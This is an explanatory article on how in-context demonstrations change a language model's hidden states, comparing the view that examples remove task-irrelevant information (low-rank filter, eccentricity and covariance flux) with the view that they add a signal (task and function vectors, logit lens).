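# What in-context demonstrations add to the task information a language model already holds

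## Prompts, hidden states and the question about examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a user who wants to sort film reviews can paste in eight reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", add a ninth with no label, and let the model continue the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the ability was first noticed in GPT-2 and gained wide attention with GPT-3, both early models from OpenAI. Researchers still disagree about what the examples do.

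*Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the query "Donald Trump, label:" as its opening case. A model may well complete it with "President". That is a sensible description, but if the user wanted to sort people by sex, the right answer was "Male", and nothing in the query indicates that. If the lines "Marie Curie, label: Female" and "Albert Einstein, label: Male" are placed before the same query, "Male" becomes the obvious continuation. If both lines ended in "Physicist" instead, the obvious continuation would be a profession.

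Each of the added lines is a demonstration, an input together with its label. A prompt with k demonstrations has the form x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_q, where each x₁ to xₖ is an input, each y is its label, and x_q is the query. Researchers call this a k-shot or few-shot prompt, and they call a prompt with only the query zero-shot. Demonstrations can improve accuracy enormously. On a set of film reviews with two possible labels, Cho and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.00% for Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, when the prompt held no demonstrations, and 90.23% when it held eight. The zero is odd because random guessing would get about half of the reviews right. Much of the explanation lies in how they scored the answers, which first requires explaining how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

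### From the prompt to a score for every token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. For example, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) note in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA models encodes "objective" as one token and "subjective" as two, "subject" and "ive". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

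The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Llama 3.2-1B), and each layer updates it. This vector is the hidden state. It starts out as the embedding, a fixed vector for the token at that position, and every layer then adds to it. In the notation of Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, the hidden state of token i after layer l is

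$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k} a_{i,k}^l + m_i^l$$

where a is the output of the k-th attention head in the layer and m the output of its feed-forward block. An attention head looks at the current position and the ones before it, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of the information there to the current state. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It follows that demonstrations have only one way into the last position of the prompt, the colon after "label", where the model has to produce its answer. The embedding of that colon is the same with or without demonstrations, so whatever they contribute must arrive through attention heads, although feed-forward blocks may then rework it.

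The hidden state is thus a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who made this way of looking at transformers standard, point out a consequence that matters for any talk of "removing" information: what one layer has added stays in the sum unless a later layer actively cancels it. A component can do so by writing the negative of what is already there, and they report hints that some attention heads and neurons do exactly this. (Their account leaves aside layer normalization, a rescaling step at the start of each layer.)

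After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row with the final hidden state at the last position, and the result is that token's score, or logit. A token scores high when the hidden state has a large component along its row. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(E_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(E_{v'} \cdot h)}$$

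Here h is the final hidden state and E_v is the row for token v. Information in the state can therefore have little influence on the output if it lies along directions nearly orthogonal to the rows for the relevant words.

Researchers often test whether a component matters by ablating it. They set its output to zero, run the model again and compare the results. In the sum above, this means removing one of the a's, so every later layer works on a slightly different state. Yang and colleagues stress that a fall in accuracy after an ablation measures how much the head mattered but doesn't show what it was doing.

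### A cloud of states in two dimensions

Most measurements in this literature concern many hidden states together, one for each query in a test set. The geometry is easiest to understand if we imagine that each hidden state has only two numbers, so that it is a point on a sheet of paper.

A few hundred dots, one per person's name, might form a long thin oval. The variance along a line is the average squared distance of the dots from their centre, measured along that line. The line of greatest variance is the principal direction, which here runs along the length of the oval. If the variance is 9 along the length and 1 across it, the principal direction accounts for nine tenths of the total variance.

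We can next draw a line through the origin, the point where both numbers are zero, and move every dot to the nearest point on that line. This is called a projection, and it keeps each dot's position along the line and discards the rest. The line is a one-dimensional linear subspace of the sheet. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a subspace can have one dimension, or eight, or a thousand.

The best line to project onto depends on the task, not on the variance. Suppose the dots for men are blue and lie above the long axis of the oval, while the dots for women are red and lie below it. Projecting onto the short axis separates the colours cleanly, even though it discards 90% of the variance. Projecting onto the long axis, the principal direction, mixes them. The long axis might reflect profession, fame or just the length of the name. If real hidden states are anything like this, a single state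 can hold the answers to several questions along different directions, and the direction with the most variance may not be the one the user cares about.

### Two ways of scoring the same state

Suppose the hidden state at the last colon encodes both the man's office and his sex. Whether the model "gets the answer right" still depends on the scoring rule. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "Donald Trump, label:", first with no demonstrations and then with two.

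| Next token | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Republican | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Politician | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Male | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Female | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| All others together | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Open-ended scoring counts an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. In the column without demonstrations, that token is "President", so the model fails. Restricted scoring compares only the permitted labels, here "Male" and "Female", and takes the more probable. Without demonstrations, "Male" has probability 0.09 and "Female" 0.01, so the model passes with the same hidden state that failed open-ended scoring. With demonstrations, it passes under both methods. "Male" is nine times as probable as "Female" in both columns, so on this one query the demonstrations would have turned a failure into a success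 under open-ended scoring without improving the model's ability to tell the two labels apart.

Cho and colleagues use open-ended scoring to test whether the model produces answers to the task on its own. This scoring makes an accuracy of zero possible on a two-label task. A model that always answered "positive" or "negative" could hardly be wrong every time, so its most probable token was almost certainly some other word in most cases. The rise from 0.00% to 90.23% is real, but it reflects both getting the model to answer in the permitted words and getting it to pick the right one.

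Real models can put more probability on the permitted answers without becoming more accurate. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured the total probability that six models gave to the permitted answers of multiple-choice questions (0.10 in the column without demonstrations and 0.90 in the other). A single demonstration that listed the answer choices raised this total markedly, while accuracy under restricted scoring stayed fairly stable as they added more demonstrations. Two of the models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate with the prompt format that put the least probability on the choices. These models are old, and each question had its own set of choices, so the demonstrations could not establish one fixed set of labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be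 larger where questions share the same labels.

Restricted scoring ignores synonyms. If the model had put most of its probability on "Woman", comparing "Male" with "Female" would miss it. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a simple test: synonyms cannot change the result if the probability outside the permitted labels is smaller than the gap between the best two labels. In the column with demonstrations, 0.10 lies outside and the gap is 0.72, so the result passes. Without demonstrations, 0.90 lies outside and the gap is 0.08, so the test is inconclusive and one would have to look at the other words, which in the table are mostly not synonyms of either label.

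Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, examined the gain from demonstrations more directly by sorting the written answers of four instruction-tuned models on nine classification tasks. In the running example, "President" would fall outside the set of labels, "Man" would belong to the set but in a form that the scoring script might not recognize, and "Female" would be a valid label but the wrong one. With five randomly chosen demonstrations, most of the improvement came from answers moving into the permitted set and the recognized form. The demonstrations also corrected wrong choices between labels, but they spoiled a comparable number of right ones, so the net gain in discrimination was small, and on some tasks negative. Discrimination improved considerably when the demonstrations were chosen to resemble the query. The finding about random examples, which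 comes from models of a few years ago, therefore does not show that examples never help a model choose between labels.

### What the examples might contribute

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. In a few-shot prompt, the repeated token is typically the colon before each label, and the head copies information about the demonstrated labels to the end of the prompt.

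Researchers extract a task vector from a hidden state or from the outputs of attention heads during a few-shot run. When they add it to the hidden state of a zero-shot run, the model performs the task. This suggests that a model can compress what the demonstrations contribute into a single vector.

The literature gives three answers to what demonstrations add when a zero-shot state can already favour "Male" over "Female" while the model answers "President", and some researchers have argued for more than one. Cho and colleagues hold that the state of a query without demonstrations contains information for many tasks at once, and that demonstrations remove what the intended task does not need. They imitate this effect in zero-shot runs with a low-rank filter, a trained map that keeps only a few directions of the state. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang,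 Cho and colleagues, 2025) argues that demonstrations mainly add a signal toward the answer words, by aligning the direction that separates the queries with the unembedding rows of the labels. The third view is that the model learns from the demonstrations which input gets which label, the part of in-context learning that Yang, Cho and Inoue call task learning.

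## The view that examples remove what the task does not need

A forerunner of the removal view is the idea that demonstrations help a model pick out a task it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. This is puzzling because GPT-3's developers never trained it to learn from lists of examples, and ordinary text rarely looks like such a list.

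Xie and colleagues start their explanation from ordinary text. A document usually keeps to one subject and one format. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell from the first lines that the text is a biography. They call the hidden property that shapes a document in this way a "concept". A model that has learned to infer the concept from the beginning of a document can do the same with a prompt, as long as the lines of the prompt share a concept.

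### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

On this account the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts θ it knows, and each concept counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\;d\theta$$

By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Each additional demonstration multiplies this product by the demonstration's probability under the concept, so concepts that make the demonstrations unlikely lose weight quickly.

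Suppose a model has learned three tasks that could fit the line "Donald Trump, label:", which are stating a person's sex, party or profession. Based on its training text alone, it assigns these tasks probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The user then puts "Marie Curie, label: Female" in front of the query. A line like that has a probability of 0.5 if the task is sex, 0.05 if it is party and 0.01 if it is profession. The last two are above zero because training text contains mistakes and odd formats. Multiplying gives 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for sex, 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for party and 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for profession. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.071, gives the new probabilities. A second demonstration of the same kind would update them in the same way.

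| Demonstrations | Sex | Party | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| One | 0.704 | 0.211 | 0.085 |
| Two | 0.969 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

If the sex task gives "Male" a probability of 0.95 and the other two tasks practically never produce that word, the model's overall probability for "Male" rises from 0.095 to 0.67 and then to 0.92 as the demonstrations make the other two tasks less probable. The probability within the sex task stays at 0.95 throughout, so the demonstrations have taught the model nothing about who is male.

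Before the division, the product for the sex task also fell, from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.025. It ended up highest only because the products for the other tasks fell much faster. Probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering those of the other tasks is the same as raising that of the sex task. The Bayesian account alone therefore can't show whether demonstrations remove something or add a signal. Researchers can tell these two views apart only by looking at hidden states.

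### When the choice succeeds

Xie and colleagues also proved when the right concept wins. With n demonstrations, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the right one, θ*, changes by the factor exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

In the invented case, this value is log(0.05/0.5), about −2.3, for the party task and about −3.9 for the profession task. A rival task's weight approaches zero as n grows, as long as its value stays below zero.

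Real prompts are harder, because they string together lines that don't belong together. In a biography "German" might lead to an occupation, but hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such joins have a low probability under every concept, the right one included, and they can mislead the model. The proof therefore needs a condition, which they call distinguishability. If each demonstration is m tokens long, it reads

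$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every rival θ. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token of a demonstration. The terms on the right bound the damage from the unnatural start of each demonstration and from the separator in front of it. In plain words, each demonstration has to supply more evidence about the task than the awkward joins can spoil. If it does, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows without limit.

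The sum on the left runs over all tokens of a demonstration, so the inputs also help identify the task. Even a list of names with no labels would be some evidence that the text is about people. Where the condition fails, the concepts that the model can't tell apart make similar predictions. Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the remaining excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m.

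The theorem assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text perfectly, that the right concept occurs in that text, and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, was built from five such concepts to test whether real networks behave the same way. Small transformers were trained on it from scratch and tested with up to 64 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer model reached about 60% and a 16-layer model about 85%.

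In their control experiments, adding demonstrations made no difference to accuracy when the model had been trained on a single concept, presumably because it had only one concept to choose from. A model trained on text with random transitions between tokens didn't learn in context either, although it had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Demonstrations also failed to help when the prompts came from five concepts that did not occur in training. This third result closely fits the theory that demonstrations select from tasks the model already knows and can't add new ones.

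This shows that selection can arise in a network trained on the right kind of data. It doesn't establish that large language models work this way, because the dataset was made to match the theory. In the invented case, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because the order of factors doesn't change a product. But on GINC, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 is also known to be sensitive to order. In some settings, the small models did worse with the first few demonstrations than with none, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the distracting format of the prompt.

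A sharper objection is that language models may violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of its data carries no information. Roughly, the learner's predictions must not drift in a foreseeable direction as it takes in more examples drawn from those same predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing prior knowledge out of language models, cites evidence of such violations. This makes a strict Bayesian account doubtful, but the looser idea that demonstrations are evidence about an underlying task is still in use. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), for example, examines which parts of a task's definition a model can recover from demonstrations.

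### From tasks to directions in the hidden state

The Bayesian account does not specify where in the network tasks compete. Cho and colleagues locate this competition in the hidden state at the last token. Two of them, Cho and Inoue (趙 and 井之上), had laid the groundwork in *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, a study of small models trained on artificial data. It treats a query as a mixture of attributes and in-context learning as the process of finding the relevant ones. Even a single-layer transformer had some success at this, and additional demonstrations helped it only a little.

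The later hypothesis carries the idea over to real language models. A drawing in the paper breaks the state for "Donald Trump" down into a sum:

$$h_{\text{Trump}} = \text{Human} + \text{Male} + \text{President} + \dots$$

Each term stands for a component of the vector along its own directions. On this hypothesis, all the components are present together in a zero-shot prompt, including those the task needs. Cho and colleagues call such a state non-selective. Nothing in it favors "Male", so the later layers produce whatever happens to dominate. When demonstrations come first, attention heads suppress the components that the task does not need, and what remains leads to "Male".

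The few directions that survive form what is called the task-verbalization subspace. It has to account for both the task and the way of expressing its answer, because the same task can use different labels. For example, a user who sorts reviews might want the answers "positive" and "negative", or a plus and a minus sign.

A gap in the leading explanation of in-context learning motivated the removal view. Zhao (2026), in *The Mechanistic Basis of In-context Learning*, first explains in-context learning as copying, in which the model finds demonstrations that resemble the query and induction heads copy their labels. Copying can't supply a label that no demonstration contains, yet models still get some of these cases right. On MR, a set of film reviews, Llama 3.2-1B had an accuracy of 0.00% without demonstrations and 44.92% with eight demonstrations, none of which had the query's correct label.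 Removal is a natural explanation. Eight positive reviews still show that the task is about sentiment, and once other information has faded, the model can answer "negative" to a negative query even though the word appears nowhere in the prompt. Zhao presents removal as a process that runs alongside copying, not as a replacement for it.

The zero-shot figures give this view some support. Over six classification datasets, Llama 3.2-1B averaged about 1% without demonstrations and 71% with eight. However, language models do not always score near zero without demonstrations. Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct, a small model that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, labelled 74% of the MR reviews correctly without any. The prompts also reveal more about the task than "Donald Trump, label:" does. Each review comes between the words "review" and "sentiment", which nearly names the task. Llama 3.2-1B still fails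 on every review, but it may have more trouble identifying which words to answer with than which question to answer. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since the subspace is supposed to cover the wording too, but it makes the failure less dramatic than the opening example suggests.

### The filter

If the zero-shot state really contains the answer among other things, then discarding the right things should be enough to make the model answer correctly, with no demonstrations at all. Cho and colleagues test this with a low-rank filter made of two matrices. The first one, the encoder, has d rows and r columns and turns the d numbers of the hidden state into r numbers. The decoder, with r rows and d columns, turns these back into d numbers, so that the rest of the model can work with them:

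$$h \;\longmapsto\; h\,W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder also adds a trained constant to each of the r numbers. In the imaginary cloud on a sheet of paper, men lie above the long axis and women below it. With r = 1, the encoder could keep only the second coordinate, and the decoder could put it back in the same place. A man's state at (5, 1) would become (0, 1), a woman's at (4, −1) would become (0, −1), and the information in the first coordinate would be lost. In Llama 3.2-1B, d is 2,048. With r = 8, all the information about a review that reaches later layers has to fit into eight numbers.

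The researchers insert the filter at one layer, and only at the last token of a zero-shot prompt. In every later layer, they also prevent this token from attending to earlier ones. Otherwise the model could read the review again after the filter, and a correct answer would reveal little about the filtered state. They then train the filter's two matrices on 2,048 prompts with known labels to make the correct label more probable, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. They go through the prompts four times and update the filter after every 32, for a total of 256 updates. They then test it on 512 new queries with open-ended scoring.

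They repeated the procedure for different layers and values of r. *文脈内学習におけるタスク指向情報除去のメカニズム* (趙, 楊 and colleagues, 2026), the same team's short Japanese version of the study, plots the results for Llama 3.2-1B on SST-2, a collection of sentences and fragments from film reviews. The plot covers r values of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 2,048, and layers 0 (the embedding) to 16 (the last). Without a filter or demonstrations, the model gets 4.49% of the SST-2 queries right, and filters with a small r raise its accuracy far above that.

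The accuracy a filter can reach depends on the layer, partly because of the experiment's set-up. At layer 0, the last position holds only the embedding of the colon, which is the same for every review. The model can't look back at earlier tokens, so it has to give every review the same answer. A filter with r = 0 has this effect at any layer because it erases the state. By the higher layers, attention heads have carried information about the review to the last position. 趙 and colleagues separately measured how well the state at each layer encodes the text of the query, and accuracy begins to rise at the layers where this measure does.

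That pattern is good evidence for the first part of the hypothesis. The filtered model has no demonstrations and no further access to the review, so the information that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones must already have been in the zero-shot state. The unfiltered model had the same information but did not use it.

It is less obvious that the filter helps by removing information. r only sets an upper limit on the number of directions that get through. A filter with r = 2,048 could let everything pass, but it could also learn to block most of it. A filter with a small r could remove very little if nearly all the variance in the states lay along the few directions it keeps. Cho and colleagues rule this out in two ways. They first calculate how much variance the r directions of greatest variance contain. No projection onto r directions can preserve more than this, so the filter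 must lose at least the remainder, which was substantial.

They also checked whether the directions that the encoder reads lie within the span of the 64 directions of greatest variance. They projected each direction onto that span and divided its projected length by its original length, so a ratio of 1 would mean that it lay entirely within the span. The ratios were low, so the filter discards much of what varies most between reviews. However, a random direction would have a ratio of about 0.18, so a low ratio does not necessarily mean that training steered the encoder away from the 64 directions.

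### Separating the task from its wording

A further experiment supports the double name of the subspace. The team first trained a filter on SST-2 with the usual answers, "positive" and "negative", then changed the required answers to "A" and "B" and trained it again. Accuracy was 0.88 when they retrained both the encoder and decoder matrices, 0.84 when they retrained only the decoder, and 0.00 when they retrained only the encoder.

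A new decoder could express the sentiment as "A" or "B" almost as well, so the encoder's r numbers already contained the sentiment in a form that did not depend on the words "positive" and "negative". The old decoder wrote its output along directions that led the model to the old words, and changing what the encoder fed into it did not help. 趙 and colleagues conclude that the encoder extracts the task information, while the decoder controls the wording by aligning its output with the unembedding rows of the answer words.

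This division of labour shows that the trained filter does more than discard information. Its decoder also learns where to put the information so that the model produces the right words. It is therefore unclear how much of the result comes from information already in the state and how much comes from training the filter on 2,048 labelled examples.

### Two measures of compression

The filter is an artificial intervention, so Cho and colleagues also had to show that demonstrations change hidden states in a similar way in ordinary prompting, without the filter. They used two measures, both of which describe the last-token states for a whole set of queries taken together.

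Eccentricity is the share of the total variance that lies along the principal direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the states (the table of variances and covariances of their coordinates), its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the principal direction, the next one at right angles to it, and so on. Then

$$\text{eccentricity} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

A value near 1 means that the cloud is almost a line. It indicates how concentrated the states are, but not whether they are concentrated on anything useful. The second measure, covariance flux, addresses that. It is the variance of the states after the filter divided by their variance before it:

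$$\text{covariance flux} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top \Sigma\, W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad W = W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix and so gives the total variance. If most of the variation between queries lies in directions that the filter lets through, the flux is high. The filter has r = 8, and there is a separate one for each layer. Its training used only zero-shot prompts, which is important for the argument. If few-shot states turn out to concentrate in the same directions, this can't be because the filter was fitted to them.

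The cloud on the sheet of paper shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose the variance is 9 along the oval's length, where points differ by profession and fame, and 1 across its width, where they differ by sex. The filter keeps only the variation across the width. Demonstrations then gradually compress the cloud along its length.

| Variance along the length | Variance across | Eccentricity | Covariance flux |
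|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The flux rises throughout. Eccentricity first falls, because the compression shrinks the original principal direction, then rises once the direction of sex becomes the principal one. If sex had been the principal direction from the start, both measures would have risen together.

Variance stands in here for information, which researchers usually measure by entropy. Cho and colleagues justify this for states that follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. If r of the eigenvalues are above zero, the entropy is

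$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(2\pi e\,\lambda_1) + \dots + \log(2\pi e\,\lambda_r)\right]$$

so shrinking the variance along any direction lowers it. In the toy cloud, the reduction from 9 to 0.25 takes away ½ log 36, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Both measures are ratios, though, and they would also rise if the useful direction grew while everything else stayed the same.

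### What happens as demonstrations accumulate

Cho and colleagues drew two different sets of up to 256 demonstrations for each of the 512 test queries and recorded the state at the last token, which gave them 1,024 states for each layer and number of demonstrations. For Llama 3.2-1B on SST-2, both measures end up higher with many demonstrations than with few, mainly in the middle and later layers. They expected little from the early layers, which still process low-level features of the text. Accuracy on SST-2 rises from 4.49% without demonstrations to 87.40% with eight, but its curve has a different shape from those of the two measures.

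The concentration is far from complete. On SST-2, the flux does not rise much above 0.40, even with 256 demonstrations. If the filter projected states onto eight directions, a flux of 0.40 would leave about 60% of the variance outside them. An ordinary prompt therefore has a much milder effect than the artificial filter, which removes everything outside those directions.

On SST-2, eccentricity first falls and then rises, as in the toy cloud. Cho and colleagues explained this by plotting the states from layer 13 along their main directions. Without demonstrations, positive and negative queries separate only along the third direction, so the two directions with the most variance have little to do with sentiment. With four demonstrations, the queries separate along the first direction, and eccentricity reaches its minimum. Adding more demonstrations further compresses the other directions,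 which makes the cloud more elongated.

In the same plots for MR, by contrast, the first direction separates the two labels from the start, and eccentricity rises without first falling. Both datasets consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, so the difference probably comes from the quality of the texts. MR has complete sentences with a clear verdict, whereas SST-2 includes fragments such as "video, and," which would hardly suggest sentiment to a reader who didn't know the task. The contrast supports the removal view, because both curves fit the idea that compression spares the directions that separate the labels and acts on the others. But this explanation was proposed after the curves were seen, and it rests on one layer of one model.

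### Instructions and wrong labels

Cho and colleagues also tested instructions without demonstrations. They put a sentence before the MR reviews asking the model to predict the sentiment, and in a second version they also named the permitted answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.2-1B rose from 0.00% with no instruction to 42.19% with the plain instruction and 46.68% with the answers named. Instructions barely changed either measure, while demonstrations changed both markedly, and the team infers that instructions work by a different mechanism. A model can therefore get much better at a task without the compression that the two measures detect, so a rise in accuracy after adding demonstrations does not by itself show that they removed information the task does not need.

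If demonstrations merely indicate the task, a prompt that labels each review "positive" or "negative" at random should still work, because it shows the kind of text and the kind of answer. With random labels, Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy fell only slightly on MR, from 90.23% to 88.77%, but fell more on SST-2, from 87.40% to 77.44%. Eccentricity on MR was lower than with correct labels but higher than with no demonstrations. This agrees with the removal view if mismatched labels make the task less clear and so weaken the removal.

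Demonstrations that all carry the wrong label for the query are harder to explain on this view. They produced an even stronger concentration than normal ones, but accuracy dropped to 44.92% on MR and 15.14% on SST-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that a prompt with only one of two labels specifies a narrower task, so the model treats more of the state as superfluous, including some of what it needs. They say the effect is weaker on tasks with more than two labels because a missing label narrows the task less. If they are right, removing too little or too much lowers accuracy, and neither measure can be used to predict the right amount.

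## The view that examples add a signal toward the answer words

The low-rank filter gets a zero-shot prompt to work by discarding most of a hidden state, whereas two research groups had done so two years earlier by inserting information into one. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". They asked whether the model condenses the demonstrations into a single vector that represents the rule and then applies that vector to the query.

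In an ordinary run, the two steps are hard to separate because the state at the last arrow can draw on both the demonstrations and the query in every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore split the steps between two runs. In the first, the model reads the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and they record the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer. In the second, the model reads only "Corn →", and they replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the recorded vector. The vector contains nothing about corn, and the second prompt contains no demonstrations, so an answer of "Yellow" means that the vector supplied the rule.

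They tested seven models with up to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without the vector or demonstrations, their accuracy was only 10–20%. For example, LLaMA 13B named the right capital for 17% of countries from a zero-shot prompt alone, 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations. The vector worked less well for naming the previous letter of the alphabet, where the three figures were 5%, 34% and 50%.

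The vector can even override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. When the demonstrations changed verbs from present to past tense but the inserted vector came from a task that changes verbs to their "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

### Adding instead of overwriting

Overwriting the zero-shot state at the arrow erases everything it held and replaces it with the same vector for every query, so the later layers have to retrieve "Corn" again through attention. The experiment therefore can't show whether the erasure or the new vector made the difference. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, come closer to an answer because they add their vector to the state without erasing what was there.

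They built the vector from attention heads. First they gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, in which each input had a random answer, so that the rule was hard to infer. Then they replaced the output of one head, a, with its average output ā over correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer y:

$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

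They averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. These heads attend mostly to the labels of the demonstrations. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, in percent.

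| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | Shuffled labels | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

They included only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is the share of few-shot successes that the vector restores. The choice of heads mattered, since adding GPT-J's average few-shot state instead, without singling out any heads, brought zero-shot accuracy to only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the vector for English–French translation it wrote "tous les jours".

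This is probably the simplest argument for the second view. Adding the same vector to every query's state leaves the differences between states unchanged, so the variance in every direction, the eccentricity and the covariance flux at that layer also stay the same. The model nevertheless starts to perform the task. Later layers may well suppress information irrelevant to the task, but that suppression would be a consequence of the added signal.

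Later work tried to define such a vector more precisely. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a criterion for when a model has formed one: inserting it must bring performance above the zero-shot level and close to the few-shot level. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of what each demonstration in the prompt contributes.

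### Whether the vector spells out the answers

The logit lens reads a vector by multiplying it with the unembedding, as if it were a final hidden state, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Todd and colleagues found that the vector for naming capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and that the past-tense vector gives "received", "changed" and "killed". For most of their tasks, the top tokens were possible answers. Hendel and colleagues sometimes found words that describe the task. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for French-to-English translation gives "English" and "translate", although neither word appeared in the prompt. But the method often gives nothing useful. The capitals vector from Pythia 12B decodes to "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters.

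Even where the decoded words make sense, they can't be the whole explanation. A vector that raises the scores of Paris, London and Moscow in the same way for every query would give the same capital for every country if the model used it only at the end. Some later step has to combine it with the query. The layer-by-layer results support this, because the vectors work when added in the early and middle layers, but their effect drops sharply in the late ones. If they only raised the scores of the answer words, adding them in the last layers should also work.

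Todd and colleagues also tried to rebuild their function vectors from the decoded words. They searched for a new vector that matched the original's scores on its top 100 tokens, then tested it on zero-shot prompts. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Matching all of the roughly 50,000 tokens raised antonym accuracy to 39.6% but lowered capitals accuracy to 29.0%. Function vectors therefore appear to contain information beyond their top decoded words.

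*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also finds, in newer models, that how well one can read the answer with the logit lens is a poor guide to how well a function vector works. For an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, the logit lens scores 0.08 on giving a word's first letter, while steering with a function vector scores 1.00. On reversing the sentiment of a text, the logit lens scores 1.00 and steering scores 0.36.

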